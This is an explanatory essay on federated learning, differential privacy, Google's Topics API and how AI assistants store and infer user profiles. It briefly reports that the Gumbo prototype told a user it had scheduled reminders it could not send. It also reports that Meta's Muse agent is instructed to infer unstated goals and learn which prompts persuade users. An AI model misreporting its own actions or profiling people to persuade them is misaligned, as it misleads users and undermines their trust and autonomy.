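A device that learns only from its owner will miss things that other people already know. When a new politician's name appears in the news, a phone cannot suggest the spelling if its owner has never typed it. The usual solution is to collect everyone's typing on a server and look for patterns. Federated learning, which Google researchers introduced in 2016, finds the patterns while leaving the text on people's devices.

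A server sends the same model to thousands of phones. Each phone trains its copy on the text it holds and sends the resulting changes to the model's internal numbers back to the server. The text stays on the phone. The server averages the changes, usually giving more weight to phones with more text, and updates the shared model. It then sends out the new version, and the process repeats.

A phone's model updates can reveal information about its owner. If an update strongly raises the probability of a rare surname, the owner has probably been typing that surname. Researchers have also reconstructed whole pieces of training data from updates. Secure aggregation addresses this by giving the server only the total of many phones' updates.

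Suppose three phones have updates of +4, +1 and −2 for one number in the model. Before sending anything, pairs of phones agree on random numbers. The first phone adds 10 to its update and the second subtracts 10. The second also adds 3, and the third subtracts 3.

| Phone | Real update | Random numbers | What the server receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | +4 | +10 | 14 |
| Second | +1 | −10 + 3 | −6 |
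| Third | −2 | −3 | −5 |
| Total | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The random numbers cancel out, so the server gets the right total and the right average of 1, although each figure it received is meaningless by itself. In practice, the random numbers come from a far larger range, and the method also has to work when phones drop out halfway.

The total may still reveal something about one person. If the server knows what two of the three phones sent, it can subtract those updates from the total to obtain the third. If only one person types a certain phrase, a model that has learned the phrase must have learned it from that person. Hiding the individual updates does not prevent this, because the finished model still contains the phrase.

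### A limit on what one person's data can change

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced differential privacy in 2006. It sets a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change a system's output, and systems stay within that limit by adding a measured amount of randomness.

Take two sets of data, D and D′, that are the same except for one person's data. Let M be the procedure that turns data into a result, with some randomness in it. M is differentially private if, for every set of possible results S,

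Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

and the same is true with D and D′ the other way round. The left side is the probability of getting one of the results in S when the data includes this person's real information, and the right side has the probability of getting one when it doesn't. The number ε (epsilon) sets how far apart the two may be. If ε is 0, the probabilities are equal and the person's data makes no difference, but then nobody's does and the result is useless. If ε is 0.1, they differ by at most about 11%. If it is 10, one can be 22,000 times the other, which is hardly a limit.

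The easiest example, randomised response, predates the definition. The statistician Stanley Warner proposed it in 1965 as a way of asking people embarrassing questions. Suppose an employer wants to know how many of its staff have ever come to work with a hangover. Each person tosses a coin in private. If it lands heads, they answer truthfully. If it lands tails, they toss again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever the truth is.

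A person gives the true answer with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. So somebody who has come in with a hangover says "yes" with probability 3/4, and somebody who hasn't says "yes" with probability 1/4. The ratio between the larger and smaller probabilities is three for both "yes" and "no", so e^ε = 3 and ε = ln 3, or about 1.1.

The employer can still work out the overall figure. If p is the true share of people who have come in with a hangover, the share who say "yes" will be about

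3/4 × p + 1/4 × (1 − p) = 1/4 + p/2

If 40% say "yes", then p/2 is 0.15 and p is 30%.

The survey does tell the employer something about each person. Before it, the best guess for any employee was 30%. The figure is now 56% for somebody who said "yes" and 12.5% for somebody who said "no". However, the person who said "yes" can truthfully point out that the coin may have decided the answer.

This kind of privacy reduces accuracy. At these figures, the employer needs about four and a half times as many people to match the precision of honest replies to a direct question. With 100 employees, the estimate of 30% would have a standard error of nearly 10 percentage points, while with a million it would be a tenth of a point. The method therefore suits a company with a vast number of users much better than one with few.

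The protection also weakens with repeated questions. If the employer asks the same question ten times and everyone tosses new coins each time, the ratio of three compounds to as much as 3¹⁰, or 59,049. Nine "yes" answers out of ten are strong evidence that the person's true answer is "yes". A system with a small ε per answer can therefore reveal a lot over a year, unless it limits the number of answers or reuses old ones.

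If each person's own device adds the noise, as with the coins, nobody else has to handle the true answer. Alternatively, a server can collect the true data and add noise to the result. This takes much less noise for the same ε, but people have to trust the server. Federated learning with secure aggregation is a compromise, because the server receives only totals and noise can be added to those.

All of this protects a person's contribution to the data, but it does not prevent others from using the findings to draw conclusions about that person. Suppose a larger survey of the same kind finds that 80% of employees who order two strong coffees before nine have come to work with a hangover. Anna does this one morning, and the employer's software marks her as a likely drinker.

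Differential privacy has worked as intended here, since the survey would have come out much the same without Anna. For the same reason, refusing to take part wouldn't have helped her. She was affected by a non-distributive group profile, which is true of most people who order as she does but may be false of her. She may, for example, have a new baby. Her protection would have to come when somebody applies the profile. If the coffee machine had no way to tell that the order was Anna's, the software could not have marked her. A user-held profile can provide this protection, but mathematical noise cannot.

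### Advertising inside the browser

FIDIS took its coffee-machine design from proposals for targeted advertising. Advertisers usually learn people's interests through third-party cookies, small files that let an advertising company recognise the same browser on many websites. A browser could instead infer its user's interests itself and release only those.

Google attempted this in its Chrome browser with the Privacy Sandbox, a project it announced in 2019. An early proposal, FLoC, grouped people with similar browsing histories and gave advertisers the group's label, but researchers found that the labels could help to track people. Topics succeeded FLoC, and *A Public and Reproducible Assessment of the Topics API on Real Data* (Beugin and McDaniel, 2024) describes it in detail.

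Chrome sorted the websites a person visited into 469 topics, without sending the browsing history anywhere. Each week it picked the person's top five. When an advertising company on a website asked, Chrome gave it up to three topics, one for each of the last three weeks. For each week, there was a 5% chance that Chrome drew the topic at random from the whole list instead of from the person's top five. A company could receive a real topic only if it had been present on a site about that topic that the person had visited.

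The random 5% was meant to let people deny any particular interest. Topics is similar enough to randomised response to compare the two. If Chrome picks evenly among the top five topics, it discloses each with a probability of about 19%. A topic outside the top five comes up only by chance, with a probability of 5% divided by 469, or about 0.01%. The first figure is nearly 1,800 times the second, which corresponds to an ε of about 7.5 for one week's topic, compared with 1.1 for the coin tosses. A Topics user's denial is therefore much less believable than the employee's, though people may also have less reason to deny an interest such as gardening.

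Google's stated aim for Topics was to make it "difficult to reidentify significant numbers of users across sites". *Interest-disclosing Mechanisms for Advertising are Privacy-Exposing (not Preserving)* (2023), an earlier paper by Beugin and McDaniel, sets a stricter standard, arguing that a truly private system would make it impossible to reidentify any user across sites. People who accept the same measurements can still disagree about whether Topics worked, depending on which standard they use.

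In a later study, Beugin and McDaniel simulated Topics on the real browsing histories of 1,207 people in Germany over five weeks. Each week, at least 93% of them had a set of top five topics that nobody else in the group had. Unique sets are likely because even the 220 or so topics that turned up in the data allow about four billion different sets of five. At least 47% of people also kept three or more of their topics from one week to the next, so a profile could be used to recognise its owner later.

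Advertisers see only one topic a week, with noise, rather than the whole top five. The researchers estimated that two websites comparing the topics they had seen would have a 2% chance of re-identifying a person after one week, 3% after two and 4% after three. That is far better for privacy than a third-party cookie, which is designed to recognise the browser every time, but still much worse than a random guess among 1,207 people, which would be right less than 0.1% of the time. In a country with millions of users, more people would share each set of topics, which should make re-identification harder, but advertisers would also watch for much longer than three weeks. In the earlier simulation of 250,000 people with stable interests, over 60% were not guaranteed an anonymity set of more than ten people after ten observations.

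Google's changes to Topics show how advertisers' interests conflicted with its privacy design. Companies that tested Topics complained that they kept getting subjects such as "News", which describe almost everyone. Google responded by ranking topics first by their value to advertisers and then by how often they occurred. A topic that fewer people share is more useful to an advertiser, but it also makes the anonymity set smaller.

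Another part of the Privacy Sandbox, Protected Audience, went further by moving the choice of advertisement into the browser. Advertisers could put a browser in an interest group, such as one for people who had looked at a certain pair of shoes. The browser stored the membership and ran the auction for the advertising space. In principle the website did not need to receive the person's interests, but researchers found ways to make the system leak information about users.

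In *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies* (Chavez, 2025), Google announced on 17 October 2025 that it would retire Topics, Protected Audience and most of the other Privacy Sandbox technologies, citing low adoption. The UK's competition authority released Google from its commitments on the project the same day, according to AdExchanger's *Google pulls the plug on Topics*.

For *The Rise and Fall of Google's Privacy Sandbox*, Grib, Verna and colleagues (2026) visited the 10,000 most popular websites every week from June 2025 to see who used the Sandbox. Of the 265 organisations that had registered for its restricted tools, 50 were using at least one part of the Sandbox in the first week and 41 by January 2026. Use of Protected Audience fell from about 8% of sites to almost none by early August, more than two months before Google gave up on it. Topics was still on about 17% of sites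 in January, counting those where the researchers' software had accepted the consent notice.

Companies never had to find out whether private advertising works, because in mid-2024 Google decided to leave third-party cookies on by default. Advertisers could therefore keep a familiar tool that revealed more. Grib and colleagues found ordinary third-party cookies on at least 70% of sites in Chrome. Mozilla's Firefox separates third-party cookies by website, so a company can't use them to follow a person from one site to another. Companies still set these restricted cookies in Firefox on about as many sites as they set ordinary ones in Chrome, so they evidently adapt when they have to. Grib and colleagues suspect that only regulation could bring about a larger change.

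Advertisers got less from Topics than from cookies, and privacy advocates did not support it. Apple, Mozilla and Brave all declined to put it in their browsers because they thought it revealed too much about users.

### Phone keyboards

The same ideas have worked much better in phone keyboards. In 2017 Google began testing federated learning in Gboard, its Android keyboard, to improve word suggestions. Phones train the model when they are idle, charging and on unmetered Wi-Fi, so that people don't notice. In 2018 Google's researchers reported that a model trained this way predicted the next word better than one trained on a server, because people's real typing was better training data than the text the company could collect. By 2023 all of Gboard's neural next-word models had a differential-privacy guarantee. Since 2016 Apple has learned which emoji and new words are popular from data that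 phones add noise to before sending.

A phone keyboard's shared model is a group profile of how people write, learned from many phones. The names of the owner's friends and the odd spellings she prefers can stay in a personal dictionary on her phone. The phone combines the two as she types, without needing the server.

Personalising a keyboard this way is easier than personalising advertising, for several reasons. One company controls both the keyboard and the server, so it does not have to persuade an industry to change. The model is small enough to run on a phone. The person types the correct next word a second later, so the phone can learn from it without asking them anything. A bad suggestion also does almost no harm, because the person just keeps typing.

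The keyboard's task is also modest, since it only has to predict what she will type, not find out what she wants.

### Ronny goes to Tokyo

FIDIS tested its ideas on a harder task in a story about a man called Ronny, who is in Tokyo for the first time to attend a workshop. He has invited a colleague from Croatia to dinner and has to choose a restaurant quickly. His pocket computer holds his preferences: anonymity, classical music, diet food, local food and medium prices. The computer sends these to a restaurant database, which compares them with what is open nearby.

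| Restaurant | Music | Diet menu | Prices | Local food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steak house | Rock | No | Medium | Not stated |
| Fish restaurant | Classical | Yes | Medium | Yes |
| Fast-food chain | Not stated | Yes | Low | Not stated |

The fish restaurant matches, so its address appears on Ronny's screen and he can book a table. Restaurants also have profiles, which describe the customers they want. A restaurant seeking customers who will pay high prices does not appear, because Ronny has asked for medium prices.

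Like the hotel room that follows a guest's list of wishes, this system does not learn. It uses the preferences that Ronny and the restaurants typed in, but not his colleague's tastes. FIDIS then added learning, so that the device or the restaurants' own equipment could record which wines Ronny orders, whether he has dessert, how far he will walk, whether he likes to eat with other people from the conference and what time he gets home. His device would store all this and show different parts of it to different services. He would see fewer restaurants, each a better match. FIDIS noted that he might lead "a rather boring kind of life", with little chance of surprise.

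The better match also makes him less anonymous, and he asked for anonymity. Five yes-or-no preferences give 32 combinations, and plenty of visitors to Tokyo would share his. If his device also sends the database his wines, his walking distance and his bedtime, hardly anyone will share the full combination.

To keep the user in control, FIDIS wanted all data and profiles to stay on his device. It ended the case by asking whether the same level of intelligence could be reached if only the user's own device could construct profiles, but it did not answer the question.

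If the device has only Ronny's own history, it probably can't recommend restaurants well in Tokyo, where he has never been. It may have recorded a hundred of his dinners in Brussels, but it has no record of what people who enjoyed those restaurants thought of the ones in Tokyo. Only other people's experience can supply that. The problem is worst for a new user, whose device has no dinners recorded, and for anyone in an unfamiliar place, which is when people most want advice.

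But a device can keep its owner's profile private and still use outside data. In FIDIS's version, the preferences go to the database. The database could instead send the restaurant list to the device, which would do the matching. The request would reveal only that somebody wanted restaurants in Tokyo. The device could also download a model of which tastes tend to go together, trained by federated learning on other people's phones, with noise added to protect each person's privacy. Phone keyboards already work roughly this way, and the results from Gboard suggest that a device with such a model can do a narrow task as well as a server.

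Some obstacles would be commercial. The owner of a restaurant database may not want to give it all away, and restaurants that pay to be recommended will want to know whom they are reaching. The advertising companies that kept their cookies were in a similar position. Other obstacles depend on the task. Ronny's choice needs only a few preferences and a list that fits on a phone, whereas a conversation with an assistant has no fixed list of settings and usually needs a model too large to run on a phone.

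When Ronny books his table, he has to give his name unless the fish restaurant accepts a pseudonym. The restaurant then knows both who he is and that he is on a diet.

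## How assistants build and store a picture of the user

Ronny filled in the music and price fields in his restaurant finder, but people who talk to an assistant just ask for help with a letter or a recipe. The software has to work out which parts of the request to keep for next time.

### What Alice said and what a model can conclude

*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who asks an assistant to help her write a short email requesting sick leave from her manager. She does not describe her job, her relationship with her manager or her health, but a language model can make a plausible guess about all three.

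Monteiro and colleagues divide this process into two steps. The software first extracts facts from the user's messages, which they call memory, and then draws conclusions from those facts, which they call inference. In their example, the facts from Alice's messages include that she woke up with a fever again and that she can still send some work to a client tonight. The software concludes with 78% confidence that she may feel pressure to work while ill, and it also lists a possible ongoing health problem.

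Alice's messages contain very little information about how she feels at work. The model infers the rest from what it learned in training about offices, managers and illness. In effect, it applies a group profile to her, and the profile may be wrong. Alice may just like to finish her work before taking a sick day. Her messages are enough to check the facts taken from them, but not the conclusion about her feelings, which only she can confirm.

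A stored conclusion becomes another line of text in the software's notes. A later conversation may then start with "possible ongoing health problem" in the context window, and the model can draw further conclusions from that. Monteiro and colleagues built software that links each conclusion to the messages behind it. They showed 18 people what the software had concluded from their ChatGPT histories, and the participants were on the whole more curious than distressed.

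### From a message to a note and back

A model first has to select which details about the user to save as notes for later conversations. For each new request, the software then has to either find the relevant notes or supply all of them. It also has to change or delete a note when newer information contradicts it.

*Enabling Personalized Long-term Interactions in LLM-based Agents through Persistent Memory* (Westhäußer, Minker and Zepf, 2025) describes a system with several kinds of storage. It keeps the latest exchanges word for word. A model summarises the main topics after a few exchanges and writes a concise note for long-term storage after every exchange. The system also keeps a user profile, which starts as a form with empty categories such as age, interests, personality and tone of conversation. The model fills it in from the conversation.

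The software finds relevant notes by comparing embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but in this invented example each embedding has only two. Similarity here is the cosine of the angle between two lists, which is 1 if they point in the same direction.

| Text | Embedding | Similarity to the request |
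|---|---|---|
| Request: "Plan my meals for this week" | 0.8, 0.4 | – |
| Note: "Is allergic to gluten" | 0.9, 0.2 | 0.97 |
| Note: "Has a deadline in September" | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.54 |

The software retrieves the note about gluten and leaves the deadline out. This can fail when a useful note is about a different subject from the request. If a man asks for help choosing a desk, his bad back matters, but a note about office furniture may get a higher score. To reduce this problem, Westhäußer and colleagues add tags for the topic and the user's intention. They also link each note to the five most closely related ones, which the software retrieves along with it. When the software stores a new note, it also updates that note's five neighbours.

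The alternative is to paste the same summary into every new conversation. The model then always has the whole summary, but that includes irrelevant details, such as the gluten allergy when it is fixing a spreadsheet. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes an older version of Claude's memory that rewrote a summary every 24 hours and supplied it to each new conversation outside a project. The current version writes separate notes, sorted by topic, during the conversation.

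Notes about a user are harder to revise than to store, as ChatGPT's memory shows. OpenAI's *Dreaming* explains that the first version of this memory, launched in April 2024, wrote notes only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as a request to remember a trip to Singapore in July. Nothing updated the note when the trip was over. In OpenAI's example, a user who has returned to California asks which takeaways are still open and gets a list of restaurants in Singapore. The technology site Thurrott quotes OpenAI as saying that notes could also contradict one another.

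In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process called dreaming to ChatGPT, which goes through past chats and writes up what seems useful. The June 2026 version updates these notes as time passes, so "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026". Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives results from OpenAI's tests.

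| What OpenAI tested | 2025 system | 2026 system |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts about the user | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Following the user's preferences | 55.3% | 71.3% |
| Staying accurate as time passes | 52.2% | 75.1% |

These are large improvements for one year, but the new system still failed to follow a preference in more than a quarter of the test cases.

A system that keeps rewriting a summary also has to decide what to leave out. Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *PersonaMem-v2*, write the process as

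Mᵢ = f(Cᵢ, Mᵢ₋₁)

where Cᵢ is the latest chunk of conversation, Mᵢ₋₁ is the old memory, Mᵢ is the new one and f is the language model that writes it. The shower's running average had the same structure, but a summary can hold far more than a single number. It can record, for example, that someone likes cold water only after tennis. But if the model drops a detail at one step, it can't recover it from the summary later. It also has to choose what to keep before anyone knows what the user will ask next.

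### Statements drawn from everything on the screen

An assistant's notes usually cover only what people have told it or given it access to. In *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (2025), Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues set out to learn from everything a person does on a computer. They place their work in the tradition of ubiquitous computing and begin with Mark Weiser's imagined alarm clock, which can tell when its owner is about to wake up and offers coffee.

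A General User Model is a collection of plain-language statements about one person, each with a score for how confident the system is in it. Software takes a screenshot when the person types or clicks, and a model that can read images describes in writing what the screenshots show. A language model then explains what this might reveal about the person, writes a statement and gives it a confidence score from 1 to 10, which the software rescales to between 0 and 1. If a wedding invitation is on the screen, "is invited to a friend's wedding" gets 1.0, while "needs to buy or rent a suit" gets 0.4 because nobody has mentioned a suit.

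The language model also gives each statement a decay score, since eating ice cream is over sooner than studying for a doctorate. When the software searches for relevant statements, it multiplies the relevance of each by

e^(−2 × decay score × age in days)

With this formula, a higher score makes a statement fade faster. (One example in the paper uses the scale the other way round and gives "is a Ph.D. student" a score of 1.0 for lasting a long time.)

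| Decay score | Weight after 1 day | After 7 days | After 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 82% | 25% | 0.2% |
| 0.6 | 30% | 0.02% | Practically nothing |

A score of 0.1 is the slowest decay the model can assign on its ten-point scale. Even a permanent fact, such as an allergy, would therefore fall far down the search results within a month if it appeared on the screen only once and nothing renewed it. An application can switch off the decay for a particular search, but it would need a reason to do so.

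The language model revises its statements about the user when it receives new evidence. For one of the researchers, it had a statement that he periodically viewed ice cream recipes while writing, with a confidence of 6 out of 10. A second statement, also rated 6, said that he had sent ice cream recipes to a colleague during a meeting. The model combined them into "User is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes" and rated this 10, without using a formula to calculate the score. The two pieces of evidence do support each other, but the model also replaced descriptions of what he did with a judgement about his concentration, and rated that judgement higher than either description.

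Shaikh and colleagues then built an assistant called Gumbo, which uses these statements to offer help before anyone asks. When one of the researchers received a wedding invitation, it looked for a place where he could rent a suit within his budget. To decide whether to show a suggestion, Gumbo compares the expected results of interrupting and staying silent. Let P be the probability that the person will find the suggestion useful, B the benefit if so, F the cost of an unwanted interruption and N the cost of withholding something useful. Interrupting is better if

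P × B − (1 − P) × F > −P × N

which simplifies to

P > F / (B + F + N)

If the benefit of a suggestion is 5, the harm from an unwanted interruption is 4 and the harm from a missed opportunity is 1, Gumbo should make the suggestion when P is above 40%. In the Colorado house, the researchers set the price of discomfort themselves, but Gumbo's language model estimates every number in the formula. Too many suggestions still got through, because Gumbo applies the formula to each one separately and a tenth interruption in an hour is more annoying than the first. Gumbo's researchers added a limit of one suggestion per minute.

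### How often the statements were right

Shaikh and colleagues first tested the statements on email. Eighteen people, most of them from a university, each ran their latest 200 emails through the system, then marked 30 statements about themselves as right or wrong. Ten statements came from the full system and ten from each of two simplified versions, and they covered a range of confidence levels.

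The full system was right 76.15% of the time, and every statement with top confidence was correct. Two simplified versions, both without a proper search of past statements and one also without revision, were right 73% and 74% of the time, not significantly different from the full system. Participants preferred the full system's statements in side-by-side comparisons, so searching and revising seem to make the statements more informative without making them noticeably more accurate.

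Many of the statements were also easy to get right. One was that a participant knew the risks of investing, including the possible loss of money, which is true of almost anyone who has heard of investing. The researchers acknowledge that accuracy alone is too easy a goal. They had also asked participants to skip any statement that violated their privacy, so some errors may not have counted. The system based one confident but false statement on a phishing email, treating the scammer's subject as the participant's own interest, and the participant skipped it.

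Confidence scores are useful if they indicate how far an application should trust each statement. The Brier score measures this as the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, where the result is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. Lower is better, and the system scored 0.17, only slightly better than the 0.18 it would have scored by giving every statement a probability of 76%.

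The second test used screenshots. Five people, acquaintances of the researchers or of their acquaintances, ran Gumbo for five days. It only collected data on the first day, then made suggestions for the next four. Participants judged 79% of its statements about them correct, including one that a participant was unhappy with their job. The Brier score was 0.28, which is worse than the 0.25 earned by giving every statement a 50% probability.

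Most of the error came from the system giving low scores to true statements. Shaikh and colleagues argue that such underconfidence is the safer mistake. The scores may still be useful for ranking statements, since those with top confidence in the email test were all correct, but they are not reliable enough to use as probabilities.

Participants rated a quarter of Gumbo's suggestions 6 or 7 out of 7. For one person about to move across the country, Gumbo worked out a schedule backwards from the moving date. It had identified her roommate and their budget from messages that were only half in English. Another 21% of suggestions were promising, but Gumbo failed to carry them out. It told one participant that it had scheduled reminders for a basketball game, but it had no tool that could send them.

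Two of the five participants wanted to keep using the system. The test can show that the system sometimes works very well, but not how often it would work for others, because there were so few participants and all of them trusted the researchers enough to let them record their screens.

### Preferences that nobody states

Most of what people reveal to an assistant comes up while they are asking for something else. Jiang and colleagues built a test around this. They used GPT-5 to create 1,000 imaginary users with over 20,000 preferences, along with conversations that mostly reveal those preferences in passing. For example, a user might ask for help polishing an email that mentions what she likes to eat. Later she asks a question with four reasonable answers, only one of which suits her.

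Jiang and colleagues report 37–48% accuracy for leading models in their summary, and 40–55% for versions of GPT-5 in their detailed results. Guessing would give 25%. All of these were OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025, so the figures are weak evidence about today's best models. The types of mistake may persist in newer models. Models did worse when a user's preference went against the stereotype for someone of that background, when it had changed over time, and when a message described somebody else's preference. A system that fills gaps with group profiles would probably make the first kind of mistake. Such a system works least well for people who differ from the group, who also have the most to gain from personalisation.

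The researchers also trained a small model on this kind of question. It reached 53% when it read the whole conversation history and 55% when it read only its own summary, which was one-sixteenth as long. A short summary of a person can therefore be as useful as a full transcript, at least for imaginary people whose preferences GPT-5 wrote in advance.

People rarely say when they would prefer to be left alone. *Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2026) studied this with Coco, a desktop assistant that watches the screen and decides from moment to moment whether to offer help. Its long-term memory uses General User Models. Coco also learns from the user's reactions, counting an opened suggestion as a success and a dismissed one as a failure. It also looks back for moments when it stayed silent and the user then got stuck or asked for help.

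The researchers measured its timing with the F1 score, which combines precision, the share of Coco's offers that were welcome, and recall, the share of the user's needs that it noticed:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An assistant would score 0.33 if half its offers were welcome and it noticed a quarter of the user's needs. Shao and colleagues first tested Coco on recordings of computer work, with another AI model playing four types of user. Three language models scored between 0.12 and 0.19 before learning and between 0.35 and 0.48 afterwards. The highest-scoring model's results varied a lot by type of user.

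| Simulated user | Before learning | Given a full description of the user | After learning from reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation first | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.52 |
| Eager, hands-on | 0.14 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Learning-oriented | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Reserved | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| Average | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

On average, learning from reactions worked better than reading an accurate description of the user. That supports the old idea in ambient intelligence that people's behaviour reveals things they leave out when they list their wishes. But almost all of the improvement came from the first two users. The learning-oriented user, who wants help only when stuck, saw no improvement, and a description worked better for the reserved one. Coco also became more intrusive. After learning, it offered help at 25% of the moments when nobody needed it, up from 5%.

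Ten people then used Coco on their own computers for a week, and its average score rose from 0.20 to 0.52. On the first day it made no helpful suggestions to six of them, but by the end all six had received some. This is better evidence than the simulation because the people were real, although the study had no comparison group. The study also counted a missed opportunity only when somebody asked Coco for help. If participants got used to Coco and stopped asking, the score would have risen even if its timing had not improved.

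One researcher who used Coco for a week examined what it had learned about him. By the second day, it treated a visible "TODO" as a sign that he wanted help. By the fifth, it offered help only if he was filling in the "TODO", not if he was scrolling past it. MavHome could not make this distinction because its sensors could detect only that somebody had moved or touched a switch.

### What ChatGPT saved about 65 people

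These studies tested research prototypes, while *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined what ChatGPT had stored about real users. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right to a copy of the data a company holds on them. Eighty regular ChatGPT users, most of them in Europe and the United States, requested their data and donated it for research. It contained 2,050 saved notes from 65 of the 80 users.

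| Finding | Share of notes | How the researchers measured it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT saved the note without a request | 96% | No trigger word, such as "remember" or "save", in the user's message |
| The note contains personal data | 28% | GPT-4o applied the GDPR's definition |
| The note contains special-category data | 7% | GPT-4o applied the GDPR's definition |
| The note describes the user's mind | 52% | GPT-4o looked for desires, emotions, beliefs and similar |
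| The note is grounded in what the user said | 84% | Word overlap with the user's full history |

EU law gives its strictest protection to special-category data, such as data about health, religion and sexual orientation. Only 7% of the notes contained such data, but 54% of the people with notes had at least one that did. Health was the most common subject, and ChatGPT had saved something about it for 35% of these people.

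Of the notes ChatGPT saved about the user's mind, 73% recorded a desire, which for Dash and colleagues includes preferences and goals, and only 14% mentioned an emotion. The notes that recorded a desire made up about 38% of all notes. When ChatGPT saved something about a user's mind, it was mostly what the user wanted, which is the information anticipatory profiling requires.

The 96% figure depends on which trigger words count as a request to save something. A search for "remember" or "save" would miss a request like "keep in mind that I'm vegetarian". The paper's example trigger words are also all English, while 30 of the 65 people wrote mainly in other languages. The true share of requests is therefore probably higher than 4%, but it would have to be many times higher to change the conclusion that ChatGPT usually decides what to save. The figure also doesn't measure whether people objected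 to the notes they hadn't asked for. Some who mention a diet may well expect the assistant to remember it.

The figures for personal data are less certain. The researchers checked 100 notes by hand and agreed with GPT-4o only 74% of the time, but with each other 88% of the time. A labeller with that error rate can't measure a category of 7% precisely. The 28% is also surprisingly low, because the GDPR counts any information about an identifiable person as personal data, which would include a note on an account holder's music taste. For the psychological notes, agreement was 93%.

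The 84% figure means that most words in the notes also appear somewhere in the user's history, which included earlier notes. In a long history, many words would match by chance. Overlap with the message that triggered the note was only 47%. A separate test, in which GPT-4o judged whether each note followed from the conversation, is a better guide to how much ChatGPT inferred. GPT-4o rated 77% of the notes as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Some of the unsupported notes may have come from uploaded files that GPT-4o couldn't access.

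Most of the notes were memory in the sense used by Monteiro and colleagues, but a substantial minority were inferences. One user wrote "Give me bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana". That is a reasonable guess, but the user may have wanted music for a friend's party. The note isn't worded as a guess, so a model that reads it later has no reason to treat it as less certain than the user's name.

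The audit covered only saved notes, not the background process that now draws on past chats. Dash and colleagues give some indication of what wider coverage would add. They trained other models to imitate ChatGPT's note-taking and had them write a note for every message. The share of notes with sensitive information rose from 28% to between 32% and 35%.

### Muse's pages on people

In September 2026, Meta released Muse, a personal agent that can read a user's email and carry out errands. TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) describes the internal instructions Meta gives Muse, which users can find in their own agent's files.

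Every hour, Muse updates pages about its user and the people who appear in the chats, messages and emails it has read. The pages record how the user met each person, what interests they share, what they have argued about, and the "tensions and alliances" within a group of friends. Muse also analyses the day's conversations every night. Its instructions tell it to infer goals the user has "not said out loud", and it notes which kinds of prompts the user responds to.

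ChatGPT's saved notes are mostly about the account holder. Muse also keeps pages on people the user knows, such as a sister or colleagues, whether or not they use Muse, and each of them may appear in several friends' files. A Meta spokesperson did not dispute TIME's findings and said that Muse remembers what matters to its user, "including information about others that you choose to share". The user may have made that choice by connecting an inbox, but the people who wrote the emails did not.

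Each user's Muse runs on its own virtual machine, a simulated computer in Meta's data centres. Meta told TIME that the data does not go to its advertising system or to other users' agents. It plans to offer encryption that would prevent even Meta from reading the files. According to the instructions, however, agents "teach each other through shared lessons", for example about when a prompt is most persuasive. Muse has to remove names and other identifying details before it sends a lesson to Meta. Meta's spokesperson said the company uses these lessons to improve the product as a whole and does not pass them directly from one machine to another.

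These pooled lessons are group profiles, similar to what Google learns from phone keyboards. Google mathematically limits how much one person's typing can change Gboard's models, whereas Meta told TIME that it protects people by removing identifying details. Removing them may be enough for a lesson such as "short messages work better in the evening", but a lesson about the only vet in a small town could identify her without a name.

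The instructions describe what Meta wants Muse to do, but they don't show how accurate the pages are. An error in General User Models is some reason for caution, since they also drew on email and wrongly inferred a person's interests from a scammer's message. An hourly update can correct such a mistake if later emails contradict it. Otherwise, it stays on the page, and a contact who has never seen the page cannot correct it.

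### What ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini store

OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* and Anthropic's help page describe what the two assistants currently keep.

| | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Past chats, saved notes, the user's standing instructions, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on plan and region | Chats, and tasks that Claude carries out in the cloud |
| Form | A summary that the software keeps updating, or a list of separate notes in the older version | Separate notes by topic |
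| What the user can see | A summary that may leave out some details | All the notes |
| Sensitive subjects | Can appear if the user mentions them | Left out unless the user opts in |
| Never saved | No categories listed | Government ID numbers, financial account numbers, criminal history and immigration status |

Claude's memory is on by default for individual users and off by default for organisations. ChatGPT's settings vary by plan and region, and its newer memory is off by default for health-care customers and some regulated businesses. With either assistant, a note the software made from a chat can remain after the user deletes the chat.

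Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* counts health, race, ethnicity, religious beliefs, politics and gender identity among sensitive subjects. Users who opt in get a notice each time Claude saves sensitive information. In January 2026, Dash and colleagues found a similar promise on OpenAI's help page, which stated that the company had trained ChatGPT not to remember sensitive information unless the user asked. The current page does not include this statement.

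TechRadar's *You can now give Claude access to memories of previous conversations*, written when Claude looked up old chats only on request, reported that Google's Gemini drew on conversations and, with people's permission, on their Search history and Google account data. Search history includes things people looked up without meaning to tell an assistant, so it is closer than conversations to the behavioural records that ambient intelligence relied on.

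Claude's exclusions apply only to what it saves as notes. A separate feature lets Claude search users' past chats when they ask, and those chats may well include conversations about their health. This feature is on by default for paying users once they have access to it. The exclusions also do little to prevent inference. For example, a note that somebody never takes calls between Friday evening and Saturday evening records a working preference, which Claude is meant to remember, but a model can guess the person's religion from that note alone.

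## Where the comparison with ambient intelligence fails

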